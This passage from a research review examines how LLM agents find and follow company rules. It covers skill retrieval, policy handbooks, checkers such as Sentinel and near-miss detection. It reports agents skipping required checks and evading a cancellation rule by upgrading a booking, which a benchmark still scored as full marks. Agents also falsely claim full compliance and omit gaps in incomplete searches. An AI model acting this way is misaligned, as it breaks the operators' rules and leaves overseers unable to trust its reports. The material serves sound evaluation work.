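Every method more than doubled the share of relevant skills that the agent opened, and the language model and the combined method restored success to about its original level. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, too many for a model to read in one list, the agent using the combined method still opened 55.2% of the relevant skills and solved 50.4% of the tasks. Preselection did not improve success in libraries with ten irrelevant skills.

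Preselection also reduced the amount of text processed. An agent with the full list of 1,000 processed almost two million tokens (words or parts of words) per run, because the list stayed in its context at every step. With either preselector that used a language model, the total was about 550,000. Preselection added a median of 19 seconds with the language model alone and 41 seconds with the combined method. Runs without preselection averaged 17 minutes.

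More seriously, an agent can't open a skill it is not shown, and even the combined method left out 18% of the relevant skills. For a company with a rule book, preselection moves some misses from loading back to search, where the problems of the previous section apply. A selection made at the start also can't account for rules that begin to apply later, like the bank's rule against raising a credit limit during a dispute. Liu and colleagues suggest revisiting the selection while the agent works, but did not test this.

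### Whether agents open skills when they need them

An agent that opens few skills might still do well if it opens them at the right times. Su, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* using SRA-Bench, a set of 5,400 problems in areas such as medical calculation, logic and programming. The 636 relevant skills are part of a collection of 26,262. For each problem, a keyword search listed 50 candidates by name and description, and the model could open any of them or none.

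The researchers first compared problems where the list contained a relevant skill with problems where it did not. Most of the smaller models opened skills at roughly similar rates in both cases. Llama-8B opened one for 73.7% of problems when a relevant skill was listed and 64.1% when none was, and Llama-70B opened skills slightly more often when none was relevant. The two strongest models opened skills much more often when a relevant one was listed. The rates were 43.5% with a relevant skill and 8.2% without for GLM-5.1, and 36.6% and 3.6% for GPT-5.4. The researchers' conclusion that agents open skills at similar rates in both cases therefore doesn't hold for these two models.

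Part of that difference may come from the type of problem. GPT-5.4 opened a skill for 74.7% of medical calculations but only 0.4% of logic problems, and keyword search is also much better at finding the medical skills. Still, the two models seem able to recognise when a list has nothing useful in it. They have more trouble recognising when it does, since both opened nothing for more than half of the problems where a relevant skill was listed.

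Su and colleagues then tested for "need-awareness", whether an agent opens skills more often for problems it can't solve alone. They gave each model the problems without any skills and separated those it got right from those it got wrong. Among problems with a relevant skill on the list, the eight models together opened a skill for 36.9% of those they could solve alone and the same share of those they could not. They opened a relevant skill for only 30.5% of the problems they had failed alone. GPT-5.4 showed the largest difference in the expected direction, opening a skill for 40.2% of the problems it could not solve and 34.4% of those it could. An agent does not know beforehand which problems it will get wrong, so these results may reflect overconfidence more than a decision to ignore help.

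All six models in this comparison scored higher when they had to pick one of the 50 skills than when loading a skill was optional. Llama-70B scored 59.2% with a forced choice and 48.5% with an optional one, barely above its 47.8% with no skills.

### How much of a policy handbook agents read

The studies so far concern instructions that help with a task. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying binding rules. Its agents handle US healthcare administration in a simulator with 20 applications, guided by a handbook of 1,290 documents that includes medical policies, insurance criteria and procedures for contacting patients. The handbook opens with a table of contents that directs the agent to the chapters for its role. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software completed 28.0% of the 75 tasks.

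Each task has a list of the policies that a correct decision relies on. Chen and colleagues went through the logs of all 6,750 trials and counted how many of these policies the agent had accessed by opening or searching the files. The average was 29.3%. They call this policy-read recall, and it varied greatly between the three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Successful trials | Failed trials |
|---|---|---|
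| Care management (a nurse enrols a patient and plans care) | 82.3% | 62.9% |
| Utilization management (an insurer reviews a request) | 26.3% | 21.0% |
| Prior authorization (a clinic requests approval) | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The figures for prior authorization are too low to take literally. The answer key for these tasks identifies policies by codes for points in a decision tree, and these codes rarely appear in an agent's log even when it has read the relevant policy. The low figures also pull down the overall average, which would be about 43% without prior authorization. Even at that rate, agents left more than half of the policies they needed unopened.

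Within each kind of work, agents had read more of the relevant policies in successful trials than in failed ones. But across all trials, they had read 27.6% of the relevant policies in successes and 29.5% in failures. Chen and colleagues' counts suggest that this reversal comes from care management, though they attribute it to a concentration of failures in prior authorization. Agents read by far the largest share of relevant policies in care management, but it was also the hardest kind of work to complete, so it accounts for 36% of all failures and only 17% of successes.

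The mix of tasks affects another result too. Recall was only 18.5% in failures where the agent misread a policy's wording, compared with 44.0% in failures of clinical judgment. Chen and colleagues infer that agents misread policies they had not looked at closely. But misreadings were rare in care management, and one would expect a recall of about 18% just from how they were spread across the three kinds of work. Comparing the 30 combinations gives better evidence. Those that read more of the relevant policies also tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.77). Even this doesn't prove that reading caused success, since a stronger model would probably do better at both.

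Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the handbook for one combination, Codex with GPT-5.5. Without the chapters on procedure, its success rate in utilization management fell from 32.0% to 17.3%, so those rules mattered. In prior authorization, removing both the procedures and the medical library led to slightly more success than removing only one of them. With part of the handbook available, the agent kept checking and often refused to submit a request when it was uncertain. With neither part, it submitted the request and the benchmark accepted the result, so an agent can score higher on this kind of benchmark when it has no rules to check.

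### How far skills can stand in for norms

An agent decides whether to open a rule file the same way it decides whether to open a skill, by judging a short description while it works. Skills can also contain constraints, so it is reasonable to expect agents to leave applicable rules unopened, and more often as the list grows. The exact rates for skills are less likely to apply to rules, because skills and rules differ in what makes them relevant.

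A skill is relevant if it helps the agent, but a norm can apply even when the agent needs no help. When Jiang and colleagues classified how skills had affected agents' work, 65.7% of the cases involved a useful procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. Su and colleagues regard it as rational to skip a skill for a task that the model can do alone, which makes sense for skills but not for norms. The wellness agent, for example, already knows how to renew a contract. If it opened files only when it was stuck, it would never read the sign-off clause, and making it more need-aware would not help.

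Norms are also harder to tell apart than skills. Liu and colleagues drew their irrelevant skills at random, whereas the clauses of a single rule book often concern the same suppliers, contracts and approvals. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of similarity by asking models to choose skills for a task without doing it. In libraries of 100 skills, 69.8% of the chosen skills were relevant when the others were random, but only 43.7% when the others were similar. A similar skill may still do the job. For example, when some of Liu and colleagues' agents opened "pdf-reader" instead of the intended "pdf", "pdf-reader" could well have served the same purpose. But an agent that needs the clause on suppliers that hold health data can't use the one on financial data instead.

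The people who write a rule book have some control over how it appears to the agent. They can describe a file by when it applies, for example "Open before any contract with a supplier that holds personal data", and they can make the agent open certain files before every purchase. They can also shorten the list by putting several clauses in one file. If the wellness company grouped its 1,200 clauses into 40 files, the agent would have far fewer descriptions to judge. But each description would have to cover 30 clauses, and the clause on health data could end up in a file whose description doesn't mention it.

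## When a missing fact hides an applicable rule

An agent that opens the right file can still conclude that the rule inside does not apply. The wellness agent would conclude this if it read the sign-off clause but found only "employee engagement software" in the supplier's record. To avoid the error, the agent has to notice that it doesn't know whether the clause's condition holds, since a better search of the rule book would not supply the missing fact.

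### True, false or unknown

An agent can mark each condition of a rule as true, false or unknown. "False" means that some evidence rules the condition out, such as a supplier's statement that it holds no health data. "Unknown" means that the agent has no evidence either way. Suppose the clause had a second condition and covered only contracts above $10,000. The agent could then reach these results:

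| Supplier stores health data | Contract above $10,000 | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes |
| Unknown | True | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | No |
| False | True | No |

An unknown condition doesn't always matter. If the contract is worth $4,000, the clause does not apply whatever the supplier stores, so the agent doesn't need to find out. If the contract is worth $20,000, whether the clause applies depends on what the supplier stores.

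An agent that makes the closed-world assumption treats an unknown condition as false, so it drops the clause in that second case. The miss is silent because the agent behaves exactly as it would if it had checked and found no health data. Treating the unknown condition as true avoids the miss, but then a lawyer receives every large contract whose supplier record has a gap. The agent can instead leave the condition unknown and look for the fact, or ask someone who has it.

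When the evidence did not cover the question, the three models that Min and colleagues tested with a plain prompt treated a fact's absence from the record as a "no" in 37% to 76% of cases. The researchers also had the models describe what the question asked about and what the evidence covered before judging whether the evidence was complete enough. When a model judged this wrongly, its first mistake was most often in describing what the evidence covered (45% to 72% of errors, depending on the model).

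The wording of a rule can cause the same problem. Suppose a rule says that the agent may renew without review if the supplier's data category is not "health". If the category is "unknown", a program that compares the two words will approve the renewal because they differ. *VEPA* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes formal rules for agents. The model is instructed not to let missing information accidentally satisfy a negative condition, and to exclude "unknown" explicitly where necessary.

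Some widely available software skips rules when facts are missing. One example is Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Companies can use it to control which tools their agents call (AWS Security Blog), through a service that became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A call goes ahead if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does (AWS, *Understanding Cedar policies*). But if a rule's condition mentions an attribute that the record lacks, Cedar ignores the rule (Cedar, *Policy examples*). According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist".

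Ignoring a permit rule is safe because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, but ignoring a forbid rule can be dangerous. If the wellness company forbade unreviewed renewals with suppliers that store health data, and this supplier's record had no field for whether it stores such data, a general permission to renew would let the order through. Validating the rules against a schema, which lists the attributes each record should have, should catch many of these gaps in advance.

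Another family of access rules, from the standards body OASIS, can distinguish the two cases. *acal core v1.0 csd01*, a draft standard, allows a condition to be true, false or indeterminate, and "indeterminate" is a different outcome from "not applicable". But rule-writers may have to request this treatment. In *Bug in conformance test?*, a 2011 OASIS exchange about the XACML standard, a participant explains that a missing attribute makes a rule "not applicable" unless the rule-writer has marked the attribute as one that must be present.

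### What agents do without the facts

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, published in April 2026 by Jie Wu and Ming Gong of the software company Atlassian, introduces a benchmark called PhantomPolicy. It has 60 risky cases, in which carrying out the user's request would break a company policy, and 60 safe ones with similar actions. In one risky case, a user asks the agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", which includes pay guidance that only HR and managers may see. In other cases, the recipient is a lawyer whose engagement has ended, or the user wants to delete an email thread that matters to an ongoing legal dispute.

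Wu and Gong removed policy labels from everything the agents could see. No file had "confidential" in its name, and no contact record showed whether the person still worked with the company. They also prompted the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. They then reviewed all 600 runs by hand, 120 for each of five models. The 54 to 59 violations per model mentioned earlier were 90% to 98% of the risky cases. The models also broke a policy in two to eight of the 60 safe cases, usually by doing something the researchers had not anticipated.

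The design is meant to make the violation undetectable from the text. If nothing visible distinguishes the restricted sheet from the handbook, a model can't tell them apart by thinking harder. The high violation rate therefore reflects the agents' access to facts more than their reasoning.

The agents in these runs didn't have the company's rules either. A second test is closer to the wellness case. Wu and Gong put general rules in the prompt but still withheld the facts about particular people and files. Violations fell from 95.3% of the risky cases to 40.7%. The rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the GPT models.

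Knowing the rules helped the models pick out the violations partly because the text contained clues. A simple filter that looked for visible signs, such as dollar amounts and words like "salary" or "breach", caught 40% of the violations in the first test and rarely flagged a safe run. A model that knows the rules could use the same clues. The models may also have become more cautious in general. The results for the safe cases count violations, not needless refusals, so they don't show how much useful work any added caution prevented.

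### Checking an action against the facts

Wu and Gong also built a checker, Sentinel, that has the facts the agents lack. It uses a map of the organisation that records people, documents and projects, with details such as who may see each document. When an agent reads a document, Sentinel adds it to a list of sources for that session. When the agent tries to send, share or delete something, Sentinel goes through five steps:

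1. It translates the action into changes to the map. Sending an email, for example, adds a link from each document the agent has read to the recipient.
2. It makes a temporary copy of the map.
3. It applies the changes to the copy.
4. It checks seven conditions on the copy, for example that every recipient is still active and that internal information does not reach outsiders.
5. It allows the action if all the conditions hold and blocks it if a strict one fails. If a less strict condition fails, or if the map has too little information to judge, the design calls for the agent to ask for clarification.

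In one case, an agent reads an overview written for partners and an internal financial report. The user asks it to email a combined summary to Tom, who works for a partner company. Sentinel adds a link from each document to Tom. Sharing the overview is acceptable because it is marked for partners, but sharing the report would send internal information outside the company, so Sentinel blocks the email. The agent had read both documents but had no access to their labels.

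Sentinel classified 93.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for the simple filter. It caught 267 of 304 violations and raised five false alarms. For 10 of the 37 violations it missed, its output was a request for clarification, which the researchers did not count as stopping the action.

The comparison heavily favours Sentinel. Wu and Gong designed its conditions for the same eight kinds of violation that the benchmark contains, and its map held every fact those conditions required. The filter had only the visible text and a short list of patterns. The result shows that a checker can detect most of these violations when it has the facts and the rules, but not how often a real company's records would contain that information.

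The researchers simulated an incomplete map by randomly removing people and documents from it. With the full map, Sentinel had perfect recall of the violations. Recall averaged 86.8% with 90% of the entries left and 51.6% with half of them left. Removing only the labels that show how widely something may circulate, such as "internal" or "external", reduced recall even more than removing half the entries, to 40%.

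Sentinel itself may treat "unknown" as "allow" when its map is incomplete. By definition, it should ask for clarification when it cannot judge a condition, but the published algorithm acts only on conditions it finds violated. Wu and Gong leave it to future work to make Sentinel ask when an entry is missing, instead of allowing the action by default. The checker therefore probably allowed some of the violations lost in the simulation without asking for clarification.

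### Near misses in the agent's log

In PhantomPolicy, the agents could not look up the decisive facts. In ordinary work, agents often can look them up but act without doing so. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Near-Miss*, using simulated airline customers. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancelled without checking the booking time. If the customer was telling the truth, the airline's records ended up correct, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

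The researchers call this a near miss: the agent changes a record correctly without having obtained the information that the policy requires it to check. They detect near misses in five steps:

1. Before the test, a system called ToolGuard turns the written policy into guard code for each action that changes a record. The code for cancellations looks up the reservation and compares its booking time with the current time.
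2. After a run, the detector goes through the agent's log and finds each action that changed a record.
3. It runs the guard code for that action and notes which facts the code looks up.
4. It searches the earlier part of the log for the same lookup, or for another that would return the same information.
5. If it finds neither, it records a near miss.

Six models each attempted 50 tasks four times. Of the runs in which an agent changed a record, 8% to 17% contained a near miss even though the final outcome was correct. The most common failure was not checking whether a new flight was available before moving a customer onto it. The researchers had added a tool for looking up a flight's status, but an agent could also pass this check by searching for available flights. In other runs, agents assumed that the payment method from the original booking was still valid.

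Of the six models, GPT5-chat had the lowest rate of detected policy violations but the highest rate of near misses, so the two rates measure different things. An agent like this may look careful on a benchmark where most customers are honest, but do much worse with customers who lie about when they booked.

The measurement's accuracy depends on the code that searches the logs. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the search code, the detector's results matched these labels exactly. When GPT-5.1-Codex wrote it, the detector flagged 17% to 20% of the runs, and most of the flags were wrong because the code had missed lookups that the agent had made.

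*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) applied a version of the measure to a newer model, GPT-5.4, and counted individual actions instead of whole runs. In successful tasks that required changing a record, 25.4% of the changes for the airline and 47.6% for a retailer lacked at least one required lookup. The rates fell to 15.6% and 34.7% with PolicyGuide, a second model that follows the conversation and tells the agent which step comes next. A checker that intervened only when the agent attempted a change did not noticeably reduce them.

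Benchmarks can give full marks to an agent that evades a rule, which is worse than skipping a lookup. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline task in which GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two reservations without checking, as required, that the customer had not already flown. It also upgraded one of them to business class to get around the rules on which bookings it could cancel. The cancellations matched the benchmark's expected result, and the agent received full marks.

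### Why an unchecked condition is a warning sign

An unchecked condition is easier to spot in an agent's log than a rule the agent never found. If the wellness agent renews the contract and its log contains no lookup of the data the supplier holds, a reviewer who has the sign-off clause can see that the agent skipped this check, without knowing whether the supplier stores health data. Even if the supplier stores none, the agent had no grounds for assuming so, and may make the same assumption about the next supplier.

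The reviewer has to look at what the agent's tools returned, not at the agent's account of its work. *HANDBOOK.md* describes some agents that skipped a required check and behaved as if it had passed, and it calls the agent's own report the least reliable part of the record. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a checker accepted an agent's false claim that a gift card would cover the cost of a flight change and, in another case, a false claim that a certain flight existed. Only the airline's booking system stopped the transactions.

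A customer's word isn't enough to establish a fact either. Rabinovich and colleagues tell the model that searches the log to ignore what users say. Kang and colleagues' checker accepts a customer's own choices and consent from the conversation, but requires any fact that the policy depends on to come from a tool. For the wellness company, a manager's message could establish that the manager wants the renewal, but not that the supplier holds no health data.

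### What the checker cannot see

A lookup can also fail to settle the question. An agent passes the near-miss test if it made the right lookup, or an equivalent one, before it acted. If the wellness agent opened the supplier's record and found the health data field blank, it could pass without knowing whether the condition was met. The company would need a stricter test that also requires the lookup to return a definite answer.

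More seriously, the test covers only rules the checker already has. If ToolGuard leaves a clause out of the guard code or misreads it, the detector won't test whether the agent checked that clause's conditions. Rabinovich and colleagues acknowledge that such errors directly affect their results. They also studied only policies on actions that change records, not rules on matters such as what an agent may tell a customer.

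A separate checker still improves the odds of catching the missed rule. Before any order arrives, the company can work through all 1,200 clauses of its rule book, instead of relying on a search, turn them into guard code, and have people review the code. But someone has to recognise that a clause filed under data protection governs contract renewals.

A near-miss rate of zero can therefore mean that the checker is missing conditions. Kang and colleagues found a rate of zero on a telecom company's policy. Their guard code could only check whether stored records had been looked up, but many of the policy's conditions concerned the conversation, such as whether the customer was travelling or had agreed to a price. Two of the researchers then worked out the required steps from the policy by hand. The plain GPT-5.4 agent attempted 40 telecom tasks four times each. It reached the right outcome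 in 79 of the 160 runs but followed the required steps in only 28.

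## Whether agents report that a search was incomplete

When neither the agent nor a separate checker has a rule, the company depends on what the agent reports about its own search. If the wellness agent noted that it had read 20 of 1,200 clauses and might have missed relevant ones, a manager could look further. But the agent may not notice the gap, may leave it out of the report, or may add the same warning to every report.

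*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on searches with a known complete answer. The ten collections came from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine, and each had between 4,676 and 290,956 documents. The agent had to return every document that met a condition, such as every medical paper that reports acute kidney injury as a drug reaction. Between 3.7% and 8.4% of the documents qualified. Each agent searched ten random halves of each collection, for a total of 100 runs per agent. GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

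### Recognising a document and finding it

For comparison, the researchers gave each agent 100 documents per task, half of which qualified, and asked it to pick out the qualifying ones. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Agent | Precision, search | Recall, search | F1, search | Recall, 100 documents | F1, 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 56.4% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
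| GPT-6-Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 64.4% | 93.4% | 94.0% |

F1 would have been lower on the full collections even if searching them were not difficult, because relevant documents are much rarer there, though Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap of 30 points or more to the difficulty of searching. On the 100 documents, GPT-6.1-Sol wrongly accepted about 7% of the irrelevant ones. At the same error rates, in a collection where 5% of the documents qualify, it would return about seven wrong documents for every five right ones, and its F1 would be about 56%, which matches its actual score.

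Recall is the fairer comparison, since it doesn't depend on how rare the relevant documents are. The agents missed about 7% of the relevant documents when they were given them, and 18% to 37% when they had to search for them. The gap was widest in a collection of US court passages, some of which describe a cited case incorrectly. All three agents recognised 80% of the incorrect passages among the 100 documents they were given, but found only 24% to 34% of them by searching.

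The two Codex agents missed answers mostly because they never read them. They typically printed a sample of documents, wrote filtering rules based on words, numbers and negations, and ran these rules over the whole collection. In the three largest collections, 84% to 98% of the answers they missed had never appeared in the model's context. When most of an answer's text did appear in context, the agent returned it 91% of the time. Reliance on filtering rules also explains why recall fell as the collections grew. GPT-6.1-Sol's average recall was 80.0% on a tenth of each collection and 48.4% on the full collections.

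Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among sub-agents running a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and its recall barely changed with the size of the collection. Its misses could have a different cause, the smaller model's failure to recognize answers it had seen. In one search of 290,956 documents for statements that contradict a passage, Opus 5.5 missed 2,359 answers, and the sub-agents had seen most of the text of 2,345 of them.

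In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) study "oblique" queries, where a document's wording barely shows what makes it relevant. They define a task's gap as the best score a powerful model gets by judging documents placed in front of it, minus the best score of any practical search method. In one task, the query describes an exchange at a US congressional hearing without names, dates or quoted phrases, and only one of 213,650 passages is right. An agent using GPT-5.2, which searched four times and read 25 passages each time, had the right passage in its top ten for 18.5% of the queries. When the researchers mixed the right passage into a pool of difficult alternatives, GPT-5.2 ranked it in the top ten for 95.7%. In the other four tasks, GPT-5.2 put roughly two to six times as many of the relevant documents in the top ten as the best search did.

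The sign-off clause is oblique in this sense, since the order mentions neither health data nor lawyers. Search in a rule book should usually work better than this, though, because the researchers deliberately kept the documents' vocabulary out of most of the queries. Training a search model for oblique queries doesn't always help. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) describes one such model that, in one task, searched about half a million chatbot conversations for those with a given kind of error. Its top 100 results contained only 4% of the relevant conversations. A company that searched its agents' logs for missed rules could have similar trouble.

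Reviewing the results more carefully doesn't close this gap, but an agent can read a small enough collection in full instead of searching it. Zhang and colleagues had a cheap model, GPT-6-Luna, read every document in one half of each collection, usually 20 at a time. Its recall was 80.8%, close to Opus 5.5's, and it cost $29, compared with $317 for Opus 5.5. Its precision was only 43.5%, but for a rule book, precision matters less than recall.

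### What agents put in their final messages

Zhang and colleagues read the final messages of all 300 runs and sorted them into three groups. A message "admits" incompleteness if it states that the result may be incomplete or that the agent left some documents unchecked. A message is "caveat only" if it mentions only a limitation of the method, such as sampling or keyword filtering. The remaining messages mention no limitation.

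| Agent | Admits | Caveat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

The Codex agents missed about a third of the answers on average, but in 184 of their 200 final messages they did not acknowledge that the search might be incomplete. In one of the 16 exceptions, the agent reported that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed".

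These counts measure what agents volunteer. The prompt told them to write their answers to a file and did not ask how complete the answers were, so an agent may have seen signs of a gap without reporting them. In a search for faulty programs, for example, GPT-6.1-Sol wrote early on that it would look for bugs that the sample tests might miss. It then missed 197 of the 221 faulty programs that passed those tests. A company could require every report to include a statement about completeness, but the experiment doesn't show whether those statements would be accurate.

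It also doesn't show why Opus 5.5 was so much more forthcoming. Each model ran only in its own maker's software, so the difference could come from the model, the software or the more thorough search.

### Whether a caveat carries information

A warning is informative if it appears more often when recall is low. For the Codex agents, the admissions can be compared with average recall on each collection:

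| Collection | Runs that admit incompleteness | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that contradict a passage | 14 of 20 | 23% |
| Claims refuted by Wikipedia evidence | 2 of 20 | 58% |
| Court passages that misdescribe a case | 0 of 20 | 29% |
| The other seven | 0 of 140 | 79% |

An agent's admission that its search was incomplete was a reason to suspect low recall, since nearly all the admissions came from the collection with the lowest recall. The absence of an admission was much less informative. None of the 20 runs on the court passages mentioned a gap, though none found more than 42.2% of the answers. If the runs with an admission were typical of their collections, the runs without one had an average recall of about 70%. The agents may have been reacting to the size of the collection, since the contradiction task had 145,478 documents per run and the court task had about 25,000.

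Opus 5.5, by contrast, gave an admission or a caveat in 99 of 100 runs, while its average recall ranged from 34.2% on the court passages to 97.2% on a collection of clinical trials. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing about recall from the presence of a warning. The distinction between the 72 admissions and the 27 weaker caveats might be more useful, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how it relates to recall.

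A warning can also be inaccurate. In another search for faulty programs, Opus 5.5 returned 501 and warned that the true number was probably somewhat higher, but the answer key had only 305. Opus 5.5 had found 294 of those and missed 11, but it had also included 207 programs that were not faulty.

Opus 5.5 gave a better-founded warning after looking for medical errors in 2,338 clinical notes. Two sets of sub-agents had checked every note, and the model inferred from the overlap between their findings that a few more errors might remain. It had missed three of 90 errors. The warning was based on evidence from the search, unlike a general remark that the results may be incomplete, which could be added to any report.

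Min and colleagues use a scoring method that would expose a general remark of this kind. They pair two versions of a question that differ only in whether the evidence is complete, and count a pair as correct only if the model answers both correctly. A model that always answers "unknown" gets half the individual questions right but scores zero on the pairs. A company could test its agent's caveats the same way, by giving it all the rules in one run and removing some in another.

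A report could also state how much the agent read, and a program can check this against the log. Zhang and colleagues find the five-word sequences that appear in only one document, then look for them in the output of the agent's tools. They count a document as "never shown" if none of its sequences appear and "mostly shown" if at least half do. This count doesn't require a list of the right answers, unlike the policy-read recall described earlier.

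But the share of documents an agent has read doesn't show what share of the answers it has found. On the court passages, Opus 5.5's sub-agents saw most of the text of 81% of the documents, but the agent found only 34.2% of the answers. For the papers on drug reactions, it filtered by keyword and passed on excerpts, so the sub-agents saw most of the text of only about 2% of the papers, yet recall was 78.1%. If the wellness agent reported "20 of 1,200 clauses read", a manager would know how many clauses remained unread, but not how many of those applied.

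### Reports of compliance

A false assurance is worse than saying nothing. *HANDBOOK.md* gives agents 65 office tasks at ten fictional companies, each with its own version of a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Code then checks whether the agent did what the handbook requires and avoided what it forbids.

In one task, a pharmacy's handbook required laboratory results from the past six months and barred staff from submitting a request with older ones. The result on file was one day too old, and the date was in the file's name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file and reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". In another task, GPT-5.5 processed a dismissal that neither of the two authorised officials had approved, and described the steps in its summary as required actions.

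Much of such a report may be true. Allowing one failed criterion per run raises Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on the benchmark at maximum effort from 21.9% to about 46%. But the failed criterion is often an approval or a hold, the same kind of control as the wellness company's legal sign-off.

These agents had the handbook and often cited the sections they had broken. An agent that never found the sign-off clause would have even less reason to qualify its report, because nothing in its context would contradict a claim of full compliance.

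### Noticing what is missing

Language models may also have trouble noticing absent text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to program code. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1, at 71.2%. When asked to find inserted lines instead, three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores for missing lines were about 57 points lower on average.

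Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism that links each part of a text to other parts, has nothing to link to where text is absent. Putting a visible marker in each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, since a marker would make the task easier under many other explanations too. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, so an agent may find it especially hard to notice that a single clause is missing.

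The models date from early 2025, and current ones probably do better. But the test was easier than the wellness agent's task, because the models had the complete original for comparison.

Markers can also help while an agent is still searching. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the opening summary of a Wikipedia article or a survey paper and had them write queries to retrieve the rest, passage by passage. When agents saw only the passages they had already found, they retrieved at most 42.5% of a Wikipedia article on average. All six models did better when they saw the article's outline with each missing passage marked. Qwen3-235B, for example, improved from 41.0% to 57.6%.

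In a real search, an agent has no outline of the right answers, but a company can give it the rule book's table of contents and mark the chapters the agent hasn't opened. If "Data protection" were still marked as unread when the wellness agent was about to renew the contract, the agent would at least have a reminder to look there.

### Asking for recall as a number

Kim and colleagues also asked models to state their recall as a number and scored the estimates. They constructed partly finished searches and gave the same ones to six models. Each model had to estimate what share of the article's passages the search had found. If c is the true share, ĉ the model's estimate and c̄ the average true share, one measure of accuracy is:

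R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

A perfect set of estimates scores 1. Always giving the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

The researchers then used a method called conformal prediction to attach a margin of error:

1. They took searches with known recall and computed the size of the model's error, |c − ĉ|, for each.
2. They found the margin q that was large enough to cover about 90% of these errors.
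3. For a new search, they reported the range from ĉ − q to ĉ + q.

On Wikipedia, the results were:

| Model | R² | Margin q, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.43 | 38 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.08 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | 51 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.38 | 57 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | −1.55 | 74 |

Four of the six models estimated recall less accurately than a constant guess would have. Even for the best model, an estimate of 80% means recall is probably between 42% and 100%. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the range would be 6% to 100%. All the models tended to overestimate when the search had found almost nothing, which is when a warning matters most.

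These models are older or smaller than the ones in MExAS, and they judged constructed searches rather than their own. Current agents may do better, but Zhang and colleagues did not ask their agents for an estimate. Wikipedia also makes the task easier, because a model can guess what an article on a car or a baseball player usually covers. It would have less basis for guessing how many clauses in a company's rule book apply to a wellness app. The ability to search may also make overconfidence worse. *Look It Up* (2025) found that models were more overconfident in their answers when they could search the web.

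Conformal prediction shows how far to trust the estimates, but doesn't improve them. To use it, the wellness company would need a set of past orders for which someone had identified every applicable clause, and new orders would have to resemble those past orders.

An agent can also base an estimate on a sample, but the estimate depends on how accurately the agent judges the sample. In the search of 290,956 documents, Opus 5.5's sub-agents marked 5,161 as possible contradictions. Opus 5.5 read 30 of these, judged that about 23 were real, and included all 5,161 in its answer. According to the answer key, only 26.4% of the 5,161 were real. The key contains mistakes, and a judge model that reviewed a sample of Opus 5.5's apparent errors on this task attributed about a third of them to the key. Correcting for that would raise the figure to roughly half, still well below Opus 5.5's estimate of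 about 77%.

An agent's confidence in its label for each document can be justified even when its recall is poor. In one run, GPT-6-Astra had to find the refuted claims among 25,252. It returned 1,252 and labelled the other 24,000 as not refuted. For claims without a recorded verdict, a program filled in a confidence of 0.72 to 0.95, in many cases based on how many of the claim's words appeared in the evidence. About 98% of those 24,000 labels were right, because refuted claims are rare. But the other 404 claims were refuted, which was 40% of all the refuted claims in the collection, and the model never saw 269 of them. Likewise, if the wellness agent assumed that none of its 1,180 unread clauses applied, it would be right about all but the one that requires a lawyer.

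## How lawyers estimate what a document review has missed

People also overestimate their own recall, and lawyers have developed ways to measure it without relying on the searcher's opinion. In a lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents, in a stage called discovery, or e-discovery when they are electronic. The party that receives a request searches its own files and hands over those that match. The other side never sees the rest, so it can't check directly for gaps.

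Reading every file is rarely practical. A reviewer who reads 300 documents a day would need nine years to read a million (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024, *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*). *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the US federal rules require only a reasonable search, proportionate to the needs of the case. The two sides often disagree about whether a search was good enough, and the most important measure is recall.

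### Blair and Maron's experiment

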